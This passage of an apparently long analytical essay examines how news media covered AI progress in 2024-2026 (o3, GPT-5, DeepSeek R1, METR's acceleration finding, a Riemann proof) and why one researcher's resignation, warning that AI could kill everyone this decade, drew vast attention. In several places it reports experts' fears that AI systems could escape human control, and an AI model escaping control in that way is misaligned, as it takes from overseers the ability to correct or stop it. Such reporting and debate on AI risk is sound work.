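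| GPT-5, August 2025 | 2.5 points above the previous record | Long-awaited launch | Disappointment after big promises | The name, and their own experience of using it | "Slowdown" articles in major publications, no count |
| METR's finding, November 2026 | Pace of improvement roughly doubled | Publication of the report | Chief executive had called for a slowdown | "Twice as fast" | One news agency story, widely republished |
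| Riemann proof, November 2026 | Famous problem solved | Release of the proof | AI helped to solve what had defeated mathematicians | The fame of the problem | Reports in the technology press, no count |

### Two OpenAI models and talk of a slowdown

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024, the last Friday before Christmas, and did not release it to the public until April. *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, an issue of Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, notes that o3 scored 25% on one of the hardest mathematics benchmarks, where the best score a few months earlier had been 2%. o3 came about three and a half months after its predecessor, whereas almost three years had passed between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

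Lovely claims that most big news sites didn't mention o3. He adds that the next day, readers could find headlines in the *New York Times*, *Wired*, the *Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg that suggested a slowdown. He doesn't name the sites that left o3 out, and his first claim looks too strong, because the *New York Times* and *Wired* both ran stories about o3 on the day it was announced. O3 may still have received little coverage for the size of the gain, but testing that would require searching each outlet's archive.

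Editors might have given o3 little space because hardly any readers could try the model and its name sounds like a small step from o1. Its score of 25% might also have sounded like a failure to anyone who didn't know that the previous best was 2%.

The slowdown stories weren't necessarily wrong about what they covered. Lovely credits them with important reporting, but objects to the overall impression they gave readers. He says that one method of improving AI might have been stalling just as another took over. In June 2024 he had predicted that the next generation of models would disappoint, and he changed his mind when the reasoning models appeared.

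Unlike o3, GPT-5 had a name people had been waiting for for more than two years, and they could use it immediately. It got plenty of attention, much of it about how little had changed. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* quotes a *New Scientist* headline that GPT-5's "modest gains" suggested AI progress was slowing down, and similar questions from the *New Yorker* and the *Financial Times*.

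Lovely objects that these articles compared GPT-5 with rival models from the previous few months, whereas people remembered GPT-4 as a leap over much older technology. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored only 2.5 points above o3-pro, which was two months old, but 13 points above the record from eleven months earlier.

When Lovely asked the *New Scientist* reporter which benchmarks supported the slowdown, one of the two examples was a coding test on which GPT-3 had scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. The second gain was much smaller than the first, at 26 points, but GPT-5 could have gained at most 33. GPT-5 eliminated 80% of GPT-4's errors, while GPT-4 had eliminated 67% of GPT-3's, so the same scores can be used to argue that progress slowed or that it didn't.

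METR's time horizon has no maximum score, which makes it fairer for models released years apart. Obsolete gives the figures for tasks that each model could complete half the time:

| Model | Time horizon | Increase on the model above | Months between releases | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 9 seconds | – | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 5 minutes | 33-fold | 34 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 27-fold | 29 | 6.1 |

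Lovely concedes that the smaller second increase suggests a relative slowdown, but notes that it also took less time. The last column adjusts for time using his figures and shows no slowdown. The two rates are too close, and the estimates too rough, to show a speed-up.

OpenAI caused some of the disappointment itself. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised expectations very high. At the launch, the company withdrew its older models without warning, the software had bugs, and users couldn't tell which model was answering them. Reporters were right to cover all of this, but it was a mistake to treat a bad launch as a measure of the technology.

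The *Financial Times* also cut a qualification from a quote by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy. It quoted him saying that it made sense for people to focus on AI's applications, but left out the next part, in which he said that these technologies were "still proceeding very rapidly". The newspaper updated the article after Brundage published the full quote.

Lovely suggests that if OpenAI had called o3 GPT-5, the model would probably have seemed to deserve the name. Nobody can test that now, but it's plausible. Although o3 made the larger gain, it had an obscure name and no users. Reporters judged GPT-5, which made a smaller gain, against GPT-4's reputation.

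### DeepSeek's R1 and the stock market

R1 got far more attention than you would expect from its technical merits. The reasoning model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and doesn't appear on Epoch AI's list of record-setting models. Its novelty was that a little-known Chinese company had apparently matched a leading American model at a fraction of the cost, and had made its model free to download. In late January 2025, it triggered a fall in technology shares that Obsolete puts at a trillion dollars.

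As a result, business and foreign reporters covered the story as well as technology reporters. An analysis by Agility PR Solutions, a company that sells media monitoring, found that about a quarter of the articles on DeepSeek also mentioned the chip maker Nvidia, whose shares had dropped sharply, and 35% mentioned OpenAI (Parkin, 2025, *Media Insights*). American outlets treated R1 as a threat to national leadership, and several called it a "Sputnik moment". Chinese outlets tended to present it as a victory for Chinese ingenuity. Readers could follow these aspects of the story without knowing about benchmarks.

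The firm counted about 70,000 mentions worldwide between 21 and 27 January, nearly 20,000 of them in the United States. More than 63,000 of the mentions supposedly came on Sunday 26 January, the day before American shares fell. If that date is right, the crash can't explain most of the coverage. It seems more likely that the date is wrong or that the software gathered articles in an odd way. Parkin also refers to stock market declines for OpenAI, which had no publicly traded shares. The count is decent evidence that coverage was enormous, but it doesn't reliably show when the coverage began.

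It also stops on 27 January, so it can't show how long the surge lasted. Reporters did keep covering DeepSeek. In August, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips, with encouragement from the Chinese authorities, and had gone back to Nvidia's when that failed. Reporters have nothing new to write about a benchmark score until somebody beats it, but a contest between two countries keeps producing events they can cover, such as export rules and rival chips.

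### A finding about pace on the news wires

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, came closest of the five to being a story about the trend itself. Its main conclusion was about speed, and general news outlets covered it the same day even though it did not launch a product.

Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, covered the finding for the Associated Press, a news agency whose stories other outlets republish. Their first sentence pairs it with calls by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI down. Their second mentions the company's coming stock market debut, which they later describe as possibly the biggest ever. The article thus presented a rather technical estimate as a story about a company doing the opposite of what its leader had urged, weeks before it was due to sell shares to the public.

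The article still covers the pace of progress well. It reports METR's finding that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two. It also explains that the finding might hold only for well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look bigger.

News outlets in the United States and India ran the same text. Examples include KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* in Utah and Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A group of American television stations carried it online as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). A Pennsylvania newspaper ran it with local business news as Altoona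 Mirror's *Research group* (2026), under the full headline "Research group: Anthropic AI development growing", which omits the acceleration. A keyword search would count four or more articles, although two reporters wrote the text.

Specialist writers included details that the agency story left out. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. "Twice as fast" was therefore the middle of a wide range, and a speed-up at the bottom of that range would hardly be news.

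Specialist newsletters also gave more space to the possible consequences. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, which requires capabilities to be improving, or expected to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Chan and Huamani didn't mention the threshold, though it is probably the detail most relevant to what the company should do next.

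Reporters could not have found the acceleration by following product launches. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can argue that there was a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The speed-up is clear only when the company's unreleased models are included. This makes outside assessments like METR's unusually valuable to journalists, but the supply of such stories then depends on what companies allow evaluators to see.

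It's unclear how long general newsrooms stayed interested. On 20 November, METR published an update to its time-horizon chart, and *MIT Technology Review* covered it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises that article, which mentioned the earlier finding and then described what models still did badly. METR had asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. So the specialist press was still covering the subject after two weeks, prompted by a new publication.

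General outlets had covered METR's chart before. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), on the website of a British local radio station, made the chart its main subject in February, after METR added Claude Opus 4.6. The article said AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months, but the chart shows time horizons, and a model that can handle a task twice as long isn't necessarily twice as good. Still, the article shows that an ordinary news outlet can cover the trend when a graph is updated.

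### A famous problem with a date of solution

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, the same day as METR's update. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported it that day for the technology site Futurism in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*. The article explains in one sentence that the hypothesis concerns a hidden order in how prime numbers are spread along the number line. It gives more space to the problem's status as the most famous in mathematics, which is what most readers needed to know.

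Unlike the other four advances, the proof could be understood without comparing it to earlier results. A reader can't tell whether 147 points is impressive without knowing the previous scores, but "unsolved since 1859" already includes that history. The problem also went from unsolved to solved on a single day, Friday 20 November. Earlier models had presumably been getting closer for years, through many gains in mathematical skill that never made the news, but the public heard about all that progress as one event.

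The story of the proof also had a person to quote, unlike a rise in a capability index. Alpöge said it was natural to feel the proof as an end, the loss of a guiding light, but called it "one dawn across science of something far greater".

Reporters had good reason to be careful on the first day because, as Harrison Dupré made clear, other experts still had to confirm the result. The proof consisted of millions of lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and Alpöge put its length at more than 250,000 pages. Lean's community certified it as correct on 21 November. Two days later, TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) still used "may", and its full headline added that the proof was "unreadable to humans". This was a second surprise, and it helped to prolong a story that had otherwise finished.

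Neither article says much about pace. Harrison Dupré mentions OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem two months earlier, but gives readers no idea how quickly models had improved in between. A solved problem can show that AI has improved a lot without showing how fast it is improving. Journalists also can't rely on such events, because few problems are this famous and each can be solved only once.

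### Were editors right to distrust the scores?

Editors had some reason to discount the results OpenAI reported for o3, because the company had an interest in flattering its own model. When Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025, the model scored about 10% on the mathematics benchmark, against the 25% OpenAI had reported. The two tests used different sets of problems, and OpenAI may have used more computing power, so the gap doesn't show that the original figure was false. But a newspaper that had told its readers to expect 25% from the product would have misled them.

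Later evidence favours Lovely on the larger question of whether progress was slowing. The released o3 still set a record on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI has since checked four measures of capability for a change of pace, and three of them, including its index and METR's time horizon, gave strong evidence of a speed-up. Reasoning models such as o3 seem to have driven the speed-up, but the exact rate is uncertain because several curves fit the data well.

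The predictions that followed GPT-5 have also done badly. GPT-5 scored 150 on the index, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 fifteen months later. That is a gain of about 19 points a year, compared with 14 a year over the longer trend.

Distrust of company figures also can't explain the pattern of coverage by itself. DeepSeek's low costs were a company claim too, and R1 made the front pages even though some American outlets questioned the figures. An editor who distrusts a benchmark score has a reason to wait for an independent test, but that distrust isn't evidence that AI has stalled.

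METR's finding supports the defence better. Chan and Huamani wrote that it was significant because most information about AI and its risks had come from the companies themselves. This fits the idea that independent evidence gets more attention, but Amodei's call for a slowdown and the share sale could also have drawn attention to the finding, and one case isn't enough to separate their effects.

### How far five cases go

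R1 shows that an advance can dominate the news without surpassing the best existing models, and METR's assessment shows that a finding about the pace of AI progress can get general news coverage without a product launch. The idea that large gains are ignored when they lack a familiar name or a visible consequence rests mostly on o3, the case with the weakest evidence about coverage.

Any more general conclusion runs into a selection problem. These five advances are on the list because people were already arguing about them or because they were too prominent to miss. An advance that no newspaper reported and no blogger complained about could not have made the list, yet the theory of neglected small gains is about exactly such advances. The list also omits GPT-5 Pro's gain, the smallest among Epoch AI's record-setters.

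Five cases are also too few to separate the possible causes. Five features that are each either present or absent, such as conflict or a famous name, can combine in 32 ways, and five announcements can cover at most five of those combinations. R1 had a market crash, a foreign rival and a low price all at once, so it's impossible to tell which mattered most.

Timing is a further complication, because newsrooms were trying to expand their AI coverage throughout these two years. A finding like METR's might have attracted only specialists in December 2024. Both November cases also came two months after the September 2026 surge, when many editors had just decided that AI risk belonged on the front page.

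## Why did one resignation in September 2026 draw more attention than earlier warnings?

The surge of September 2026 began when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, quit his job. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. More senior people had been giving similar warnings since 2023, so the message alone can't explain the response.

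### From a post to the evening news

According to *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026), Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he announced anything. On the evening of 8 September, Pacific time, he published seven posts on X. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He also wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" this decade.

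Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans in the next decade at more than 10% and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) reported both men's posts soon after midnight in California, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

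Television coverage soon followed. On 9 September the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, about Hubinger's estimate, which he called "not unreasonable". Coxon gave interviews to Anderson Cooper, Fox's Bret Baier and MS NOW's Ari Melber, and told Melber it could be "lights out" for humanity. By 14 September the Fox News column *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee’s viral post* (2026) was describing a "tidal wave" of coverage.

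Politicians from both American parties responded within about 48 hours. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, who was already working on legislation, arranged a briefing for colleagues. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. A week later, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, who wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules. President Trump said he had no concerns.

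Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, didn't dispute the warning either. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes him as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree" and reports that he then published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

### The warnings that came before

Lichtenberg's *Fortune* article, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026), compared the resignation with earlier exits and statements. Most of the figures below come from that article. The number of signatures on the 2023 letter is from *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), and Coxon's total is from paddo.

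| Date | Warning | Main message | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Open letter | Pause AI development | More than 30,000 signatures |
| May 2023 | Hinton leaves Google | AI is dangerous and arriving sooner than he expected | *New York Times* interview, no view count |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike leaves OpenAI | Safety has come second to products | 6.1 million views |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million views in 48 hours, or over 13 million that week |
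| July 2026 | Letter from over 1,100 AI company employees | Governments need tools for slowing AI development | No view count |
| September 2026 | Coxon leaves Anthropic | AI could kill everyone this decade | 169 million views in five days |

Lichtenberg gives the lower figure for Sharma, and UnHerd gives the higher one in an article from the week of the resignation. Both could be right if most people saw the post after the second day, which can happen once news outlets link to it, but neither source gives enough detail to check. The choice of figure greatly affects the comparison with Coxon. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* put Coxon's views at more than 110 million in the first days, about 110 times Sharma's total after 48 hours. By the end of each post's first week, Coxon's may have had only 13 times as many views as Sharma's.

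UnHerd also mentions "Something Big is Happening", a post by the startup founder Matt Shumer that got 70 million page views in the same week of February. So Coxon's reach was extraordinary for a resignation, but an AI post had already had at least a third of that reach earlier that year.

View counts are a rough measure of attention, even on X. Each display of a post on a screen counts as a view, so one person can account for several. Lichtenberg refers at one point to "over 100 million accounts", but view counts don't show how many accounts saw a post.

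Reposts, which take a deliberate click, suggest a smaller change than views do. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, reproduced Hubinger's reply on 10 September, when it had 37.2 million views and 8,720 reposts. Sharma's post had about 5,000 reposts when it had about a million views. Each post was at most two days old when these counts were taken. Hubinger's reply had about 37 times as many views as Sharma's post but fewer than twice as many reposts. X's software may have shown the reply to many people with little interest in the subject. Many may also have seen it while reading about Coxon.

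View counts don't measure news coverage, since a post can reach millions of people without any newspaper mentioning it, and a front-page story can start from a post that few people saw. There is good evidence that news outlets covered Coxon heavily, but it consists of named programmes and journalists' descriptions. Nobody seems to have published a count of articles, so it isn't possible to say how much larger the September coverage was than the coverage of Hinton in 2023. Hinton's departure may have received more newspaper coverage than view counts suggest.

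### The mathematics announced the same day

OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on the day Coxon resigned. Live Science reported that month that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The story had a famous unsolved problem, a well-known company and a specific date. It also gained a conflict when the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said OpenAI had taken up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denied having seen.

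The proof was far stronger evidence of what AI could do than a resignation was. But it gave senators nothing to demand and television presenters nothing to be frightened of. Coxon's story moved from technology reporters to political and general news within two days, and readers could follow it without knowing what a fluid equation is.

Lambert lists the Navier–Stokes result among the developments that had made outsiders take AI more seriously. But it came out on the same day as Coxon's posts, so it can't have done much to prepare the audience for them. Axios and Lichtenberg both discuss what had changed since the earlier warnings, and neither mentions the result.

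The resignation may also have reduced coverage of the proof, much as big news stories reduced coverage of disasters in Eisensee and Strömberg's study. Without counts of the coverage each story received, it's impossible to tell how much the proof lost to the resignation and how little it would have received anyway.

### A person and a plain claim

Coxon may have drawn more attention because he gave journalists a person to interview and a claim that anybody could understand. Galtung and Ruge's list of news values includes both a focus on individuals and bad news, and his claim was extremely bad news.

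Lichtenberg calls Leike's 2024 post "nearly identical", but the line he quotes from it, that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", is a complaint about a company's priorities. It reads as a workplace grievance to anyone who doesn't already know what unsafe AI might do. Sharma wrote that the world was in peril, while Coxon named the danger, the people who feared it and a date.

Axios reports that Coxon's warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger put the risk at 10%, and points out that almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster. Any reader can understand a 10% chance of dying, unlike a score on a capability index. Hubinger was also still working at Anthropic, which made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

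Coxon's departure also seemed costly. *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he told Axios he had left two months before his stock options would have vested. That counts somewhat against the suspicion, which Axios found widespread, that Hubinger's reply was a marketing exercise weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public. It would also be strange for a company to market itself by saying it has no plan for controlling its future product.

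But Hinton's case doesn't fit this explanation well. He was much better known than Coxon, he left Google to speak freely, and he has put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% to 20%. The title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about as plain as a warning can be. A clear messenger evidently helps, but these earlier warnings were also clear and drew far less attention than the September resignation.

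### An audience that had turned against data centres

Lambert attributes the greater attention to a security incident over the summer and a run of technical breakthroughs. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and says these events had dried the ground by September 2026.

Lichtenberg puts more weight on data centres, which were not yet a political issue in the United States when Hinton left Google. Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup found that public opinion shifted in February and March 2026, from an even three-way split to majority opposition. By September, a Reuters/Ipsos survey had found that 64% of respondents didn't think it was good to build data centres rapidly, and that 77% were worried about higher electricity rates. In polls by Gallup and by the Economist and YouGov, at least 71% opposed having one built locally.

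The opposition had practical effects. Data Center Watch, which tracks local campaigns, counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents had blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. Over the summer, the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania both moved to pause or restrict construction, although each had previously welcomed the industry. (*Fortune* used generative AI as a research tool for the article, with an editor checking the result, and these are second-hand figures.)

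Distrust probably links anger about electricity bills to fear of extinction, since the first doesn't necessarily lead to the second on its own. A person who already thinks AI companies are imposing costs on everyone else has less reason to assume they are handling a much larger danger responsibly. Politicians had also learned that criticising AI was popular, so responding to Coxon carried little risk.

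Fear of extinction was common before the surge. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. But this fear poorly explains the difference between 2023 and 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the possibility already concerned 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives in 2023. Opposition to data centres fits the timing better because it was new.

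The July 2026 letter is the best test of this explanation. The employees published it just after the summer's security incident, when public opinion had been hostile for months. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, all more senior than Coxon. Yet Lichtenberg found that the political response to Coxon was faster and more bipartisan than the response to the letter or any earlier warning. A primed audience was therefore not enough to produce that kind of response, at least for a letter that had over a thousand signatures and asked for tools to pace development.

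Coxon's was the only one of these warnings that came from a single person, made an explicit claim about human extinction and reached a public that had already turned against the industry. That combination plausibly mattered, but with only one such case, anything else unusual about that week could explain the attention equally well.

### How much did publicists do?

Several writers suspected that somebody had organised the whole thing. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepts that Coxon's fears were sincere but argues that he had belonged to an organised network of people worried about AI before he joined either company, and that it helped him choose his moment. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its supporters consider AI a leading risk.)

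There is decent evidence of some planning, including the newspaper exclusive. Exclusivity is on Harcup and O'Neill's revised list of news values, so it probably made the story more prominent. Lambert suspects that Coxon told safety groups in advance and asked them to spread the posts, which he describes as normal practice. On the same day, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who also warns about advanced AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast.

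The more specific allegation comes from Pirate Wires, a technology publication. It reported on 24 September that DEY., a public relations firm that represents prominent AI safety advocates, had been booking Coxon's interviews. SmokingJoe (2026) reposted Pirate Wires' summary on an internet forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. The summary relies on unnamed sources and notes that Coxon had denied working with any outside organisation.

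Even if the allegation is true, it explains less than the people making it imply. A publicist can get a guest onto several programmes in a week, but that doesn't produce 100 million views in two days or make Anthropic's alignment lead agree in public. Goertzel describes the network's methods as well honed. If campaigners had used them before, the methods were present in the smaller episodes too and can't explain the difference. Lambert seems about right to call it "opportunistic media coordination" and to think that nobody involved knew how far the posts would travel.

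AI companies plan the publicity for their launches too. Planning helps explain why a story appeared on a particular day, but it has no bearing on whether the story is true.

### Could it have been a cascade?

The last explanation does not depend on the message being special. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein describe an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and then repeat it, so that others hear it more often. Lichtenberg applies this idea to September, along with the related idea of an information cascade, in which people copy those who went before them instead of relying on their own judgement.

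Copying others can be sensible for each person and still mislead everyone. Suppose each reader judges a claim correctly 60% of the time, and the first two, judging independently, both endorse it. The third reader privately thinks it is false but endorses it too, because two judgements in favour outweigh one against. That endorsement adds no information, so the fourth reader and everyone after are in the same position as the third.

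The chance that the first two readers both endorse the claim is 36% (0.6 × 0.6) if it's true and 16% (0.4 × 0.4) if it's false. A cascade of this kind can therefore spread a true claim or a false one, and a million endorsements are no better evidence than the first two. On this account, Coxon's 169 million views are no reason to believe him more than Hinton or Sharma.

Under this theory, luck could also affect which post takes off, since that may depend on the hour it is posted or on which large accounts happen to share it first. That would fit both the surprise of people who had watched similar warnings fail to draw attention and the weak relation between reposts and views. News outlets also copy one another, as they do in media storms.

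This theory is hard to test, however, because any surge looks like a cascade afterwards. To test it properly, researchers would have to release the same warning to several separate audiences and see whether it took off in only some of them. Pure copying also doesn't fit everything that happened in September, because Hubinger and his colleagues knew what people at Anthropic believed from having worked there and didn't have to infer it from the number of endorsements. They had no comparable knowledge of whether AI will kill everyone, and most of the people who shared the posts were relying on someone else on that question.

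### Credulous coverage?

Critics of the coverage thought journalists had not separated those two questions. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, thought some of Coxon's claims were true, some speculative and some outside his expertise, and complained that the media rarely distinguished between them. He has never seen a sophisticated account of how a superintelligent machine would kill everyone. He also argues that a decade of talk about doom has made the leading companies richer, because investors take it as proof that the technology is powerful.

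Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, found "dismayingly" little questioning of where the claims came from. He cites the *Newsnight* interview, in which Hinton endorsed the 10% estimate and the presenter could only reply "Wow. Oh my god". An obvious question would have been how anybody arrives at 10% rather than 1% or 50%. Ball thinks the industry has taught the public to assume that people who build AI must know best what it will do.

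Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, went further and called the coverage a work of fiction. He points out that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and argues that stories about extinction drew attention away from pollution, harm to workers and the weakening of American regulators. He describes Coxon's main concern as sentient software, but the posts and interviews are about systems that people can't control, and a system wouldn't need to be sentient to escape control.

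The charge that coverage of extinction risk displaced coverage of present harms is plausible, since front pages and bulletins have limited room, but nobody has measured this for September 2026. In Allaham and colleagues' earlier count, existential risk made up only a small part of the coverage of AI harms. A similar count for autumn 2026 would show whether stories about extinction replaced stories about other harms or added to them.

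Defenders of the coverage can reply that Coxon's warning was news because it accurately reported what people inside the labs think. Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called his account "broadly accurate". Stronger support comes from two people who reject Coxon's prediction but accept his account of what lab employees believe. Marcus liked that the posts "cast light" on thinking at the two companies. Lambert considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing and thinks many lab employees are out of touch, but he says a substantial group of them genuinely share Coxon's views.

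That reply justifies reporting the fear, because the public has good reason to want to know that senior staff at a company think its product could kill everyone, even if the staff are wrong. It doesn't excuse an interviewer who treats the fear as a forecast. Linehan (2026) complained in the *Irish Times* article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

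Some of the most prominent explanations also included little about the pace of AI progress. Axios' article has one sentence on how far AI had advanced in the past year, and no figures. Lichtenberg's article has no figures on capability. But how worried to be about the next ten years depends partly on how quickly the models are improving, so reporters had an unusually good opportunity to explain the trend.

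### How long did it last?

New angles were still appearing in the second week of coverage. On 18 September, the radio programme *On the Media* examined what WNYC's *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* calls a "feverish debate". By 24 September, Bode was writing about the "tail end" of the news cycle. That was 16 days after Coxon's posts, which happens to match the average length of a media storm in the *New York Times*. But the "tail end" was one critic's impression, and he was keen for the story to end.

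Nobody appears to have published a count of the coverage from October to December, so it's unclear exactly how long it lasted. Magazines and blogs were still discussing Coxon in the second week of October. In November, the Associated Press mentioned Amodei's calls for a slowdown in the first sentence of its story about METR's findings. These examples suggest that the subject was still getting some attention, but they don't show whether baseline coverage had risen.

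The precedent from 2023 suggests that the attention may not last. In March 2026, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* described how the pause letter and other warnings of that year had given way to people using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. Comparing the weekly number of articles that name Coxon with the number about AI and extinction that don't would show whether the same thing was happening again. Articles naming him should decline first. If the other count also fell back to its August level, the resignation would have produced a large spike in coverage but little lasting change.

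## Does news coverage change how much the public cares about AI risk?

Before the September surge, many voters already found the extinction warning believable, but few treated AI as a priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from about three months earlier. 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two top issues.

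A quarter of all voters expected AI to cause extinction but didn't rank it among their top two issues, which leaves only about 2% who expected extinction and ranked AI that highly. Roughly two thirds of the people who ranked AI in their top two therefore didn't expect it to cause extinction, and presumably had other concerns, such as jobs or data centres. The article's title is a little unfair, though, because a voter who ranks AI third, behind rent and healthcare, may still care about it a great deal.

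News coverage could change people's opinion of AI risk, its salience (how important they consider it relative to other issues), or both. Pollsters need different questions to measure each. Someone can say they are very worried about AI and also about war, prices and the climate. But if they are asked for their top two issues, AI can enter the list only by displacing another issue.

### What agenda-setting research found

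Agenda-setting is the claim that news influences which issues people consider important. The political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". In *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw tested that idea on the 1968 American presidential campaign.

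Researchers interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not definitely decided how to vote. They asked each voter to name the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, whatever the politicians were saying. Meanwhile, they recorded the subject of each political news item in nine newspapers, magazines and television bulletins that served the town, and whether the item was major or minor. A television story, for example, was major if it ran for at least 45 seconds or was among the first three.

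The issues that got the most coverage were also the ones voters named most often. The correlation was 0.967 for major items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Since minor items matched voters' concerns as closely as major ones, the study can't show that prominence made a difference. It also compared voters as a group with the news as a whole, on only a handful of issues, so it doesn't show that people who read more about an issue ranked it higher.

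McCombs and Shaw accepted that a correlation could not prove their case. Journalists might have been covering what voters already cared about, or both groups might have been responding to the same events, such as the Vietnam War. The researchers thought both explanations unlikely. Earlier studies had found that journalists and their audiences disagreed about what was newsworthy, and none of the nine outlets was based in Chapel Hill. Few voters could follow a national campaign except through the news.

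That last argument is weaker for some issues than for others. A voter with a son in the army didn't need a newspaper to care about Vietnam. With AI, people can see for themselves how a chatbot affects their job, but nobody has experienced human extinction, so news should have more influence on how they rank extinction risk than on how they rank AI's effect on work.

### A randomised experiment with real newsrooms

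Deciding at random when stories appear is one way to separate the influence of news from that of events. For *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), King, Schneer and White persuaded 48 mostly small American outlets to let them do this. Thirty-three took part in the experiment and 17 in trial runs, with two doing both. Arranging this took nearly five years.

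For each round, the researchers picked one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or jobs. Two to five outlets volunteered to take part and agreed on a specific subject within that area, and each planned an article. The researchers then chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and randomly picked one for the outlets to publish their articles, usually on the Tuesday. In the other week, the outlets carried on as normal. The researchers ran 35 rounds between October 2014 and March 2016, and compared the number of Twitter posts about the policy area in the publication weeks and the normal weeks.

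On the first day, the articles increased discussion of the whole policy area by 19.4%, or about 4,400 posts. The effect then shrank to roughly zero by the sixth day. Over the whole week, the articles produced 13,166 extra posts, a 10.4% increase in the week's discussion. That total equals 62.7% of the posts on one ordinary day.

This is still a large effect for about three extra articles in small publications. It was similar for Democrats and Republicans, for men and women, and across regions. The increase came at least partly from more people posting. The balance of opinion in the posts also moved 2.3 percentage points in the direction the articles favoured, although this may be because different people spoke up rather than because anyone changed their mind.

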